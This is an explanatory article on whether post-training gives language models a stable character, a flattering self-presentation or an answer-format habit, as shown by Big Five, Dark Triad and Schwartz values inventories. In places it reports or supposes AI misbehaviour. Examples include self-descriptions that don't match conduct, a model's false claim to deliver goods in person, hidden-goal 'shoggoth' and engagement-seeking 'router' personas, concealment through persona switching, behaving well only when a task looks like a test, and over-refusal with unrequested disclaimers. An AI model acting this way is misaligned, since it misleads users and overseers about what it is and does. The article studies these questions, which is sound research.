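# Does post-training give a language model a character or a way of answering questionnaires?

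## What post-training does and how a personality inventory is given to a language model

A personality inventory is a standard questionnaire in which respondents rate how well short statements describe them, and a scoring key combines the ratings into scores for traits such as agreeableness or neuroticism. Psychologists wrote these inventories for people, and researchers now give them to large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. During the later stages of a model's training, its scores become steadier and, on average, rise for agreeableness and openness and fall for neuroticism. The inventory alone can't show why, because a stable character, a flattering self-description and a habit of filling in rating scales in a particular way could all produce the same scores.

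### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in documents such as books, news articles and forum threads. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model that has had only pre-training is called a base model.

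A base model has no default speaker. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Claude's developer Anthropic, compare it to an author who must understand the psychology of many characters to write them. In their example, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 finishes a story about Linda, who wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he is secretly pursuing himself. In the model's ending, David gives her a lukewarm reference, and writing this requires some representation of what both characters want and know. Given a different opening, the same model will continue a politician's speech or an angry forum comment. If the opening looks like a questionnaire, the answers will depend on who seems to be filling it in.

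Even a base model can serve as a crude assistant. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, stops where the assistant's turn begins, and lets the model continue. Marks and colleagues mention an early example whose prompt began with fourteen sample conversations, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation.

Post-training changes the model instead of the prompt. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example dialogues with good replies and train the model to predict the assistant's side. In preference optimisation, a person or another model picks the better of two replies to the same request, and training makes that reply more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scoring procedure rewards them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Developers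 mix and repeat these stages to produce the post-trained model.

None of this requires training on a personality questionnaire, but some developers do aim at traits directly. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, part of an online textbook on training from human feedback, quotes Anthropic's account of Claude 3, the first of its models to go through "character training", a stage meant to instil traits like curiosity and open-mindedness. A higher openness score would not be surprising in such a model, but it would still be unclear whether the training had changed what the model does or only how it describes itself.

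### The inventories and their scoring

The Big Five Inventory, or BFI-44, has 44 items and measures five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency toward worry, tension and low mood) and openness to experience. *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research* reprints the items with the scoring key. Each item completes the sentence "I see myself as someone who...", and the respondent rates it from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

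Item 7, "is helpful and unselfish with others", is positively keyed for agreeableness, which means that agreeing raises the score. Item 12, "starts quarrels with others", is negatively keyed, so agreeing lowers it. The scorer reverses each answer to a negatively keyed item by subtracting it from 6, so that a 1 becomes a 5 and a 2 becomes a 4, and then averages the trait's items to get the trait score.

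Here are four of the nine agreeableness items, with answers from two invented respondents. Respondent A answers each item separately, while respondent B picks 4 ("agree a little") every time.

| Item | Keying | A's answer | A, scored | B's answer | B, scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Is helpful and unselfish with others | positive | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 12. Starts quarrels with others | negative | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
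| 32. Is considerate and kind to almost everyone | positive | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 37. Is sometimes rude to others | negative | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | | 3.0 | **4.5** | 4.0 | **3.0** |

B would look more agreeable than A without the reversal. The reversal puts B's score exactly at the midpoint, which is the score anyone would get by giving the same answer to every item on an evenly balanced scale.

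The BFI-44, however, has 28 positively keyed items and 16 negatively keyed ones, and the mix varies by trait. Openness has eight positive items and two negative ones. A respondent who answered 5 to all 44 statements without understanding any of them would therefore score 4.2 on openness, 3.5 on extraversion and neuroticism, and about 3.2 on agreeableness and conscientiousness. Psychologists call this tendency to agree regardless of content acquiescence, and averaging removes its effect only when a trait has equal numbers of positive and negative items.

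Researchers also use "steadier" to mean different things. *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measures the consistency of a model's answers within a trait by their standard deviation. In the table, A's scored answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 and B's have a standard deviation of 1.0. But consistency can also mean giving the same answer when someone repeats the item or rewords the prompt, which a model can do while claiming to be both kind and rude. B is perfectly consistent in this second sense.

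Some versions add up the item scores instead of averaging them, so A's 4.5 would appear as 18. One example is the *Big Five Inventory* from OUSHI, a health research institute at a Czech university.

The Short Dark Triad, or SD3, measures three undesirable traits with 27 items, nine each for Machiavellianism (cynical, calculating manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness combined with poor self-control). Answers again run from 1 to 5, and the items are blunt, such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way." Only five items are negatively keyed, none of them on the Machiavellianism scale. Answering 1 to everything therefore produces the lowest possible Machiavellianism score, so the scale cannot distinguish a model that rejects manipulation from one that rejects every statement. Li and colleagues list 12 items for their SD3, and a score from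 a shortened form is not directly comparable with one from the full 27.

The third inventory is about values, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines in *Basic Human Values* as desirable goals that serve as guiding principles across situations. He distinguishes ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Values differ from traits, since someone may prize creativity without being creative.

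Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) measures values indirectly. Each of its 40 items describes a person, such as someone to whom it is important "to have a good time" (hedonism), and the respondent rates how similar that person is to them (Schwartz, 2021, *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*). Each value has three to six items, and its score is their average rating. Studies of language models commonly number the answers 1 to 6, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", but the table in Schwartz's repository prints 0 to 6, so raw averages from two papers may be on different scales.

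The PVQ-40 has no negatively keyed portraits to cancel a habit of high ratings. Its users instead subtract the respondent's overall mean rating from each score, a correction Borg and Bardi describe in their work on analysing value ratings. Suppose a model averages 4.5 over all the portraits, with 5.5 on benevolence and 3.5 on power. Its centred scores are +1.0 for benevolence and −1.0 for power. A second model that rates every portrait half a point higher gets the same centred scores. Post-training therefore cannot raise all ten centred scores at once, even if it raises every raw score. Schwartz justifies centring on the grounds that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure their relative importance.

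### Putting the items to a model

A researcher has to turn the paper form into prompts. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) reproduces a common BFI template: a sentence introducing a characteristic that may or may not apply, the meaning of the numbers 1 to 5, an instruction to reply with only one of those numbers, and a single statement. The inventory's 44 items therefore become 44 prompts. If each prompt starts a new conversation, the model has no record of its earlier answers, whereas a person filling in the form can look back at theirs.

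Small choices in the prompt can shift a model's answer, and researchers try to average some of them out. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, show each item twice, once with the scale running from low to high and once from high to low, and average the two results. They also replace "he" and "she" in the items with "they".

The researcher then has to decide what counts as the model's answer. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) groups the methods by whether the researcher looks at token probabilities, restricts what the model may write, or lets it write freely and classifies the text later.

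The most obvious method is to let the model write a number. Normally the software samples the reply, so a second run can give a different number. A setting called temperature controls how much the replies vary. Researchers can run the item many times and average the answers, or always take the most probable token. They can also block every token except the valid options, which guarantees an answer even when the model would otherwise have declined to give one.

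A second method uses the model's next-token probabilities instead of text it generates. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the standard procedure. The researcher ends the prompt where the answer should come, looks up the probability of each option label ("A", "B" and so on) as the next token, and rescales these probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose a model gives the labels 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.10. The most probable label is 4. Rescaling turns these into 0.05, 0.075, 0.125, 0.50 and 0.25, with an average answer of about 3.8. The rescaled values hide the fact that the labels held only 0.40 of the original probability, with the other 0.60 on tokens that are not option labels.

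Probability reading suits base models because it yields a number even when the model would have written something else. But it needs access to the probabilities, and many commercial services return them only for the top few tokens. *My Answer is C* (2024) studies a further problem with post-trained models, which is that the most probable first token may not match the answer the model goes on to write. A reply may open with the words "My answer is", for example, so that the first token has little to do with the choice. Ahnert and colleagues mention a partial remedy, putting those words into the prompt and reading the probabilities after them.

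The third way is to collect free text and score it afterwards. Li and colleagues use five short scenes, one per Big Five trait. In the scene for agreeableness, a housemate has painted the respondent's room, without being asked, to use up leftover paint. The model writes what it would do, and two other models (GPT-4 and Llama3-70b) rate the reply from 1 to 5 for the trait. The model no longer has to answer on a rating scale, but its score now also depends on the raters' judgement. The method also still relies on the model's report of what it would do, rather than on observing its behaviour.

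Song and colleagues use a measure that involves no question about the model at all, the generation-probability profile. It rests on 104 real queries, each with five prepared replies. Human raters had earlier judged how close each reply came to their own thinking, and a reply carries the tag of a trait or value if those judgements correlated at 0.30 or more with the raters' own scores on it. The researchers then compute how probable the model finds each reply. Turning this into a score for a trait or value $c$ takes two averages. Suppose query $q$ has $n_q$ replies with the tag $c$, called $a_1$ to $a_{n_q}$. The first average is over the log-probabilities of those replies:

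$$m_q=\frac{1}{n_q}\sum_{i=1}^{n_q}\log P(a_i\mid q)$$

The second is over the $N$ queries that have at least one such reply:

$$\text{profile}_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}m_q$$

A query with several tagged replies therefore counts no more than a query with one. The ranking of the traits or values matters much more than the absolute numbers.

### Why a base model may not answer at all

A base model treats an instruction to reply with a number from 1 to 5 as more text to continue. The most likely continuation of a questionnaire item may be a number, but it may also be the next item, the scoring key, or a respondent's complaint about the form, because pre-training does not make answering the default.

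Researchers can get round this by reading the label probabilities, as above, by preceding the item with worked examples, or by rewriting it so that continuing the text answers the item. *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022) used the last method, with sentences such as "I am {blank} the life of the party". All of these methods produce a score, but it is harder to say whose score it is. It may reflect the sort of person whose words tend to follow text like that, and a different lead-in could produce a different person's answers.

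Comparing a base model's scores with a post-trained model's is difficult because the two models suit different prompts. A post-trained model normally receives the item inside its dialogue format, with special markers that open and close each turn, and a base model has not been through the training that gives those markers their role. If each model gets the prompt that suits it, the scores come from different prompts as well as different training, but a shared prompt is likely to be unnatural for at least one of them.

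Post-trained models also fail to answer, usually for a different reason. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) describes a typical reply, which begins "As an AI model I cannot..." and whose first token, "As", is not a valid option. The researcher may drop the item, ask again, or force a choice. Dropping items can distort the results. If a model declines the statements about depression and worry but answers the ones about staying calm, its neuroticism score is based only on the items about calm, and a comparison from before to after post-training then uses scores based on different items.

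## Three explanations of the change and what each predicts

Suppose a researcher overcomes these problems, obtains comparable scores for a base model and its post-trained version, and finds the post-trained version more agreeable, more open and less neurotic. On the character reading, post-training gave the model a stable assistant character whose traits govern both its answers and its conduct. On the self-presentation reading, post-training taught the model to give socially desirable answers about itself, which hide variability carried over from the base model. On the format reading, post-training gave the model a habit of answering scale questions in a certain way, regardless of their content.

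Researchers already divide roughly along these lines. According to *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), some treat the scores as surface artefacts of training data, prompts or leaked questionnaires, while others think they reflect patterns of behaviour the model has internalised.

### The character reading

The fullest statement of this view is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, which builds on their comparison of a base model to an author with many characters, or personas. In their view, post-training refines the language model's picture of one persona, which they call the Assistant. This character, whose lines the system writes, is distinct from the AI assistant, the whole system that people use, but its traits largely explain what the system does.

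On this view, a training example is evidence about the character. Training a model to give reply *y* to message *x* shifts it toward the sort of character who would give that reply. One model trained to use archaic names for birds later wrote that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely.

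This explanation fits the inventory scores well. Thousands of patient, curious and helpful replies are evidence for a patient, curious and helpful person. Such a person would agree with "is considerate and kind to almost everyone", so nobody has to train the model on that item. It also explains why several traits move at once, since they belong to one character.

There is some evidence that a model's description of an assistant can affect how the model behaves. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment that trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so, yet the model responded in German when told to answer as Pangolin. However, responding in German is a much simpler instruction to follow than being considerate in a long argument with a user.

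The idea appears earlier in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, where Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a dialogue agent as playing the character sketched in its prompt. They qualify the comparison with acting because an actor studies one part in advance, while a language model keeps a distribution of characters that fit the text so far and narrows it as the conversation goes on. They credit the writer janus with the underlying picture, in which the model is a simulator and the characters are "simulacra" that exist only while it runs.

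Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person tells the model to think of an object, asks it yes/no questions, and then asks what the object was. If the person regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it never picked one.

If each item of an inventory is given in a new conversation, a base model may answer item 7 as one sort of person and item 12 as another, and its scores will scatter. Post-training would then make the scores steadier by narrowing the distribution of characters, so that the model answers as much the same character in all 44 conversations.

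Shanahan and colleagues also reject the idea that a truer self lies under the role. Users can sometimes coax a polite assistant into threats and abuse. In their view, this shows that the model can play the kinds of disagreeable characters common in its training text, not that it has an agenda of its own. They call this "role-play all the way down". Anyone who says that a model's good answers hide something therefore has to specify what they hide. The claim that they hide a different range of behaviour is much easier to defend than the claim that they hide a different self.

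Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant explains. At one extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster that people draw wearing a friendly mask. In this view, the language model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. Between these they place a "router", a simple mechanism that switches between personas and may thereby serve an aim that none of the personas has, such as keeping users engaged. They also consider that another human-like persona may be playing the Assistant, and may distort it.

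They don't claim to have settled this. Their impression, which is not a measurement, is that the persona selection model predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. They expect that much more post-training could make models less persona-like.

Even if the persona selection model is right, a questionnaire score may not show the Assistant's character, because a stable character can still describe itself wrongly. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending machine business that told a customer it would deliver the products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie, a human-like but false claim. So the character reading also has to assume that the Assistant's reports about its own traits match how it acts.

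### The self-presentation reading

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) define socially desirable responding as choosing options that the respondent believes others prefer, or that will impress an evaluator, rather than options that reflect its actual tendencies. They find it unsurprising in language models because developers tune most of them to be helpful and inoffensive.

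In its strongest form, the argument is that raters and scoring procedures reward replies that read well. A reply in which the model calls itself considerate reads better than one in which it admits to starting quarrels. But scoring one reply at a time does not test the model's claim about itself against its behavior in other conversations. Training can therefore make the model describe itself more favorably while barely changing how it behaves.

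The clearest recent proponent is Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Earlier researchers had found that models' answers to human inventories predict their behaviour poorly, possibly because the inventories ask about the wrong traits. Contreras therefore wrote items about habits peculiar to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, but the models' answers still didn't match their behaviour. Contreras suggests that post-training shapes a coherent "helpful assistant" self-presentation without making behaviour match it. Caution may be a special case because developers treat it as a virtue, so models may call themselves careful regardless of how careful they are.

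Han and colleagues similarly argue that current alignment methods make a model's language more plausible but don't ground it in regular behaviour. However, they emphasise the split between words and conduct, which a habitual way of answering questionnaires could also produce. Song and colleagues add the link to desirability. Questionnaire items contain words that reveal the trait they measure, so a model can recognise the trait and answer in the approved direction. Ordinary user queries reveal much less about which trait is involved.

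The claim that a model's answers follow desirability is separate from the claim that a different and more variable pattern of behaviour persists underneath, and either could be true without the other. A model that always claims great patience but is always slightly curt would be flattering itself, yet its behaviour would be consistent. Another model's manner might vary wildly from one conversation to the next while it answers 4 to every item because it has learned to answer 4. Its answers would hide the variation, but they wouldn't follow desirability.

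The two claims also need separate evidence. A researcher can show that answers follow desirability by varying how desirable the items are while keeping the trait they measure the same. Showing that variability persists requires measuring the same kind of conduct many times, in different contexts, in both the base and post-trained models, and comparing the spread.

A weak correlation between models' answers and their conduct does not establish the persistence claim. In Contreras's data, human raters and AI judges agreed moderately well about how the 25 models differed in behaviour (mean correlation 0.51). So the models differed recognisably in manner, but their self-descriptions mostly did not match these differences. This fits models that behave consistently but describe themselves wrongly at least as well as it fits variability left over from the base model.

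### The format reading

The best-known habit of this kind is acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the survey researcher Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect in people is around 10%. A respondent may also avoid the end points of a rating scale, favour a particular number or choose whichever option comes first.

Post-training could plausibly teach such habits, because it shows the model many requests for an answer in a fixed form and the model learns to supply one. A base model that used to continue to the next item instead of answering now returns a valid number every time, and it may favor one number. Its scores then shift and become steadier, even though only the way it fills in forms has changed.

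No paper presents this as the whole explanation, but several critics have gathered evidence for it. Contreras summarises work that found a widespread tendency in models to agree with statements regardless of their content, answers that don't group into the five traits, and scores that shift with the order of the options. Contreras also tested the same behaviours through both direct ratings and scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated (mean correlation −0.067), whereas a stable character ought to produce similar rankings. But there were only five scenarios for every twenty direct items, so noise may explain part of the disagreement.

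The format and self-presentation explanations can overlap. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* mentions one explanation of acquiescence in people, that they don't like to contradict the presumed authority behind a questionnaire. If so, agreeing is itself a way of behaving acceptably. The format explanation differs in predicting that the habit of agreeing should apply equally to flattering, unflattering and meaningless statements.

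### A simple model of one answer

A little algebra shows why the usual inventories cannot decide between these explanations. The following equation is a made-up illustration, much cruder than the models psychometricians fit to real data. It gives the answer to item $i$ on a scale from 1 to 5:

$$x_i = 3 + k_i\theta + d_i\delta + a + \varepsilon_i$$

The 3 is the midpoint of the scale. The keying $k_i$ is +1 for a positively keyed item and −1 for a negatively keyed one. The item's desirability $d_i$ runs from −1 (agreeing looks bad) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (agreeing looks good). The respondent's trait level is $\theta$, the weight it gives to looking good is $\delta$, and its acquiescence is $a$. The last term is random noise.

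After the usual reversal and averaging, ignoring noise and writing a bar for the average over items, the trait score is:

$$S = 3 + \theta + \overline{kd}\,\delta + \bar{k}\,a$$

Balanced keying makes $\bar{k}$ zero, which removes the effect of acquiescence but not that of desirability. On most agreeableness items, the agreeable answer is also the one that looks good, so $k_i = d_i$ and $\overline{kd} = 1$. The score becomes $3 + \theta + \delta$, and only the sum $\theta + \delta$ can be estimated. Adding more items of the same sort, or repeating each one a thousand times, reduces the noise but does not separate $\theta$ from $\delta$.

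In this example, a model starts with $\theta = 0.2$, $\delta = 0$ and $a = 0.3$, and post-training raises either $\theta$ or $\delta$ by 1. The table shows the model's answers to a positive and a negative item of the usual kind, and to a pair of items with neutral desirability.

| | Before | $\theta$ rises by 1 | $\delta$ rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive item, agreeing looks good | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
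| Negative item, agreeing looks bad | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Score on these two | **3.2** | **4.2** | **4.2** |
| Positive item, neutral | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Negative item, neutral | 3.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Score on these two | **3.2** | **4.2** | **3.2** |

A model that has become more agreeable and one that only describes itself more flatteringly give the same answers to ordinary questionnaire items. Neutral items, where neither answer sounds better than the other, can distinguish them because only a rise in agreeableness changes the score.

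Neutral items are hard to write because few unkind behaviors are seen as neutral. Okada and colleagues instead estimate each statement's desirability separately from its keying, and pair statements about different traits that look almost equally desirable. The model rates which of the two describes it better. In the toy equation, subtracting one answer from the other removes $a$, and also removes $\delta$ if the desirabilities match. If both statements are positively keyed, this leaves the difference between the two trait levels. A model that had actually become kinder and more diligent by the same amount would show no change on such a pair, so finding no change would not refute the character reading.

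The equation also limits what the format reading can explain. A change in acquiescence moves each trait score by $\bar{k}$ times that change. On the BFI-44, $\bar{k}$ is positive for all five traits, so a change in acquiescence moves all five scores in the same direction. The same is true of any habit that ignores what the items say, such as a tendency to answer 4, so no such habit can raise openness while lowering neuroticism. The format reading can still explain steadier answers, or shifts on scales without negative items, like the SD3's Machiavellianism scale. Explaining the Big Five pattern requires a weaker version of the reading, perhaps that the base model already leaned the same way but used the scale so erratically that its average stayed near the midpoint, and that post-training taught it to use the scale properly.

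A single rise in $\delta$, the wish to look good, pushes agreeableness and openness up and neuroticism down, because low neuroticism looks good. It should also push conscientiousness up. If conscientiousness does not rise, that would count against the self-presentation reading.

Describing real models requires at least one more term. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in scores. They had people rate 289 of the items for several properties and checked which properties were associated with the component. Models at one end gave more socially desirable answers, while those at the other end more readily endorsed statements about inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations. Each association held after controlling for the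 other. Still, six rated properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were tied to the component.

This matters most for neuroticism, whose items are largely about feelings. Suppose a post-trained model rejects any statement that implies it has feelings, so it answers 1 to both "worries a lot" and "remains calm in tense situations". Five of the eight neuroticism items on the BFI-44 are positively keyed, so it scores 2.5, half a point below the midpoint. The score is low because the model denies having feelings, not because it is calm or presenting itself favorably. Plisiecki and colleagues tentatively suggest that their component comes from post-training, since developers may want models that are agreeable but don't pass themselves off as human. They concede that large differences between models from the same company count against a deliberate policy, and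 their data can't settle the question.

### Five tests

The questionnaire alone can't distinguish the explanations, but they predict different results outside it. The table describes each explanation without mixing in the others.

| Test | Character reading | Self-presentation reading | Format reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed format, such as free text or reversed options | The change keeps its direction and rough size | The change lasts as long as the model can recognise what the question measures | The change shrinks or disappears, even when the question is just as transparent |
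| Desirability-matched items | Differences between traits remain | The change shrinks toward zero | The result depends on keying and layout, not on desirability |
| Conduct in ordinary tasks | Conduct moves in the same direction as the scores | Conduct moves little, and varies across contexts much as the base model's does | Conduct has no particular relation to the scores |
| Activations (the model's internal states) | Steering along one direction changes answers and conduct together | Steering along a direction for looking good changes answers and leaves conduct alone | Steering along a direction tied to the scale changes answers even to meaningless items |
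| The model away from its default character | Answers and conduct change together | Answers spread out, while conduct changes little because it already varied | The answering habit stays as long as the scale does |

The conduct test helps distinguish the character explanation from the other two, but does little to distinguish those two from each other. Changing the format and matching desirability are more useful for that. The activation test depends on whether steering along a direction changes both the model's answers and its behaviour. Finding the direction isn't enough, because a model may represent kindness in order to write about kind people.

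The fifth test requires dislodging the default character, for example with a role-play prompt, a long emotional conversation or steering. The self-presentation reading predicts that this would change the questionnaire answers far more than the conduct, because on that reading the model has a polished set of answers but its behaviour was variable to begin with.

### Where the readings overlap

The most likely complication is that post-training may select a character who is helpful and courteous but also describes itself favorably when asked, as many courteous professionals do. Favorable self-presentation is then one of the character's traits, and both quantities in the toy equation rise. If $\theta$ goes up by 0.4 and $\delta$ by 0.6, the ordinary items still move from 3.2 to 4.2, and the neutral items move to 3.6.

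In this case, matched or neutral items can estimate how much of the change each reading explains, but not which reading is right, and both camps should expect a partial fall. The activation test is also harder to interpret, because steering the model toward its assistant character would change its kindness and its self-promotion together. Lu and colleagues' "Assistant Axis", a direction that seems to encode a model's identity as an assistant, could have this problem.

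A model's behavior can still distinguish between the explanations, provided the task doesn't look like an assessment. A character that wants to make a good impression will also behave well in an obvious test of honesty. The useful comparison is between tasks that look like tests and ordinary requests that call for the same trait. If the model behaves well only in tasks that look like tests, the character is behaving well mostly to make a good impression.

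Training a model to deny things about itself may create a character that hides what it believes. Marks and colleagues discuss developers who train their assistants to say they have no emotions or deserve no moral consideration. The model may infer that the Assistant believes otherwise and is hiding it. A low neuroticism score would then come from a real and stable character whose traits include concealment.

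The other complication is that a character may be active only in some contexts. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the model to answer well in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could do this by being Alice most of the time and becoming Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither persona would be lying, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics and Alice is never asked, but the system as a whole would be withholding information it has.

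A personality inventory's rating scale may bring out one persona and a user's coding problem another. The answers could then describe the first persona accurately but be useless for predicting how the second behaves. The conduct test would show a gap between answers and behavior, as the self-presentation reading predicts, even though the answers weren't flattering. A change of format could also switch personas, and the scores would then move as they would if the format reading were right.

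The chat format also doesn't reliably mark where the character appears. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a user message consisting only of the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it continued with what looked like the middle of a Python script, and no assistant appeared. In another experiment, something like the Assistant's preferences affected text that wasn't the Assistant's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write part of the *user's* message, in which the user was about to flip a coin. On heads, the user would ask a harmless probability question; on tails, they would ask for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants of the setup, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

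If a character appears in some settings and not others, comparing a questionnaire from one setting with conduct from another can't distinguish a dishonest self-description from a change of character. Both have to be measured in the same context, so a researcher could put the inventory items and the behavioural task into one conversation, then repeat the pair in many different conversations. If different characters are taking turns, answers and conduct should agree within each conversation but vary between conversations. If the model is describing itself too favourably, its answers should differ from its conduct in every conversation.

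## Measuring the change and checking whether the answer format explains it

Han and colleagues compared six base models with their post-trained versions. They collected 27 outputs for each questionnaire item, varying the prompt and the temperature so that the results would not depend on one wording or one sample. After post-training, the models scored higher on agreeableness and openness and lower on neuroticism, and their answers varied less. The correlations between traits also grew stronger and closer to those in human data.

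It is unclear how much less the answers varied. The 2025 text gives the drop as 40 to 45% in one place and 60 to 66% in another, and the summary published with the 2026 conference version gives no figure. The two ranges would nearly agree if the smaller one described standard deviations and the larger one variances, since a 40 to 45% fall in standard deviation is a 64 to 70% fall in variance. But the match isn't exact, and the ranges may instead come from different questionnaires or traits.

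Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families. As with the six pairs above, their comparisons of base and post-trained versions suggested a shift toward socially desirable traits.

An older comparison, *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024), used multiple-choice questions instead of a rating scale. Its test, TRAIT, has 8,000 questions developed from the 71 items of the BFI and the SD3. In one question, someone who walks to clear their mind has invited friends along, which made the walks sociable instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four replies suit a person high in the trait being measured, here extraversion, and two suit a person low in it. Two psychologists checked 200 of the options and identified the intended level 97.5% of the time.

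In TRAIT's staged comparison, agreeableness rose by 22.9 points after supervised fine-tuning and by another 0.6 after preference optimisation. Raters choose between replies only in preference optimisation, so this is some evidence against the idea that their taste for flattering replies produces the high score. The self-presentation reading could still be right, because the example dialogues used in supervised fine-tuning can also contain flattering self-descriptions. The comparison also can't separate character from format, since a model first learns both the assistant's manner and the habit of answering in the requested form during supervised fine-tuning.

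### Why steadier answers are ambiguous

Suppose a base model rates the item "is considerate and kind to almost everyone" many times, each time in a new conversation. Its answers vary partly because it answers as different sorts of people, some kinder than others. They also vary because the same sort of person doesn't always give the same answer. If $X$ is the answer and $C$ is the character who gives it, the total variance is the sum of these two parts:

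$$\operatorname{Var}(X)=\operatorname{Var}\big(E[X\mid C]\big)+E\big[\operatorname{Var}(X\mid C)\big]$$

The first term measures how far apart the characters' average answers are. The second is the average variance of the answers within each character.

Suppose a base model's answers have a variance of 1.44, of which 0.90 comes from differences between characters and 0.54 from variation within them. If post-training only selects one character, the variance falls to 0.54. If it falls to 0.10, the model must also have started to answer more consistently as that character. The character may be better defined than the earlier ones, or the model may have acquired a habit such as nearly always choosing 4.

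Selection alone can remove only the variance between characters, unless the selected character happens to be unusually decisive. If variance fell by 60 to 66% in Han and colleagues' models, selection could explain the whole fall only if differences between characters made up about that share of the base models' variance. Comparing the models' default answers can't show whether they did.

A researcher could find out by fixing the character in the prompt. Both models would receive the same detailed description of a respondent, perhaps a retired nurse who hates arguments, and rate the items many times. The researcher would then repeat this with many other descriptions and average the variances. With the same invented numbers, the possible results are:

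| Answer variance | Default prompt | Character fixed by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.44 | 0.54 |
| Post-trained model, if training only selects a character | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Post-trained model, if training only sharpens answers | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Post-trained model, if training does both | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The right-hand column applies only if the description specifies everything relevant about the character, which a short description won't do. Given "a retired nurse", the base model could still produce many different nurses, so some of the variance between characters will remain.

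The same experiment can detect a habit of giving the same answer regardless of content. A model that nearly always answers 4 will do so for both the peaceable nurse and a ruthless landlord, so its average answers for the different descriptions will be close together. A model that has a default character but no such habit should still be able to answer differently for the two.

Some evidence suggests that post-training improves answering even when the respondent stays the same. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) gave models a person's answers to other questions on a questionnaire and had them predict that person's yes or no to a new one. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B was right 48.8% of the time and the post-trained version 64.1%. Since both versions were imitating the same respondent, a different default character doesn't obviously explain the gain.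 But higher accuracy doesn't imply low variance, because a model could be accurate on average and still erratic.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers more stable without giving it a single character. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 2,100 long personal essays, each labelled with its writer's Big Five profile. The essays they drew on were split almost evenly between high and low on every trait, so the training did not favour one personality type. They then told each model to answer a Big Five inventory as someone with one of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits. The prompts used three answer formats: a number, a phrase such as "slightly agree", or a letter.

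The average variance across the four models and three formats with reported figures fell from 1.76 before this fine-tuning to 1.35 after it. When the training prompts also contained about half of the questionnaire's items with answers, the average was 1.31. Most of the drop therefore came from training on essays without rating scales, and adding the questionnaire items had little further effect.

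This counts against both the simplest version of the format explanation, that models become steadier because they learn to fill in scales, and the view that steadiness is a sign of character. The best score on the full profiles was 3 out of 32, where guessing would get one, and it came from a model that had not yet had any of this fine-tuning. So the answers became steadier without fitting the person described any better. The variance is calculated across all 32 profiles, so part of the fall may even mean that the models became worse at telling the profiles apart. The starting models also included GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already post-trained, so the experiment shows the effect of extra fine-tuning, not how a base model becomes an assistant.

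### Reversing the scale and reordering the items

The easiest way to check the effect of the answer format is to reverse the scale. If a model always writes 4, its answer means "agree a little" on the usual five-point scale. On a reversed scale, where 1 is the strongest agreement, the same answer means "disagree a little" and is scored as 2. The two scores average to 3, the midpoint, which cancels out the model's preference for the number 4. A model that responds to the statement and agrees a little will write 4 on the usual scale and 2 on the reversed one, and both are scored as 4.

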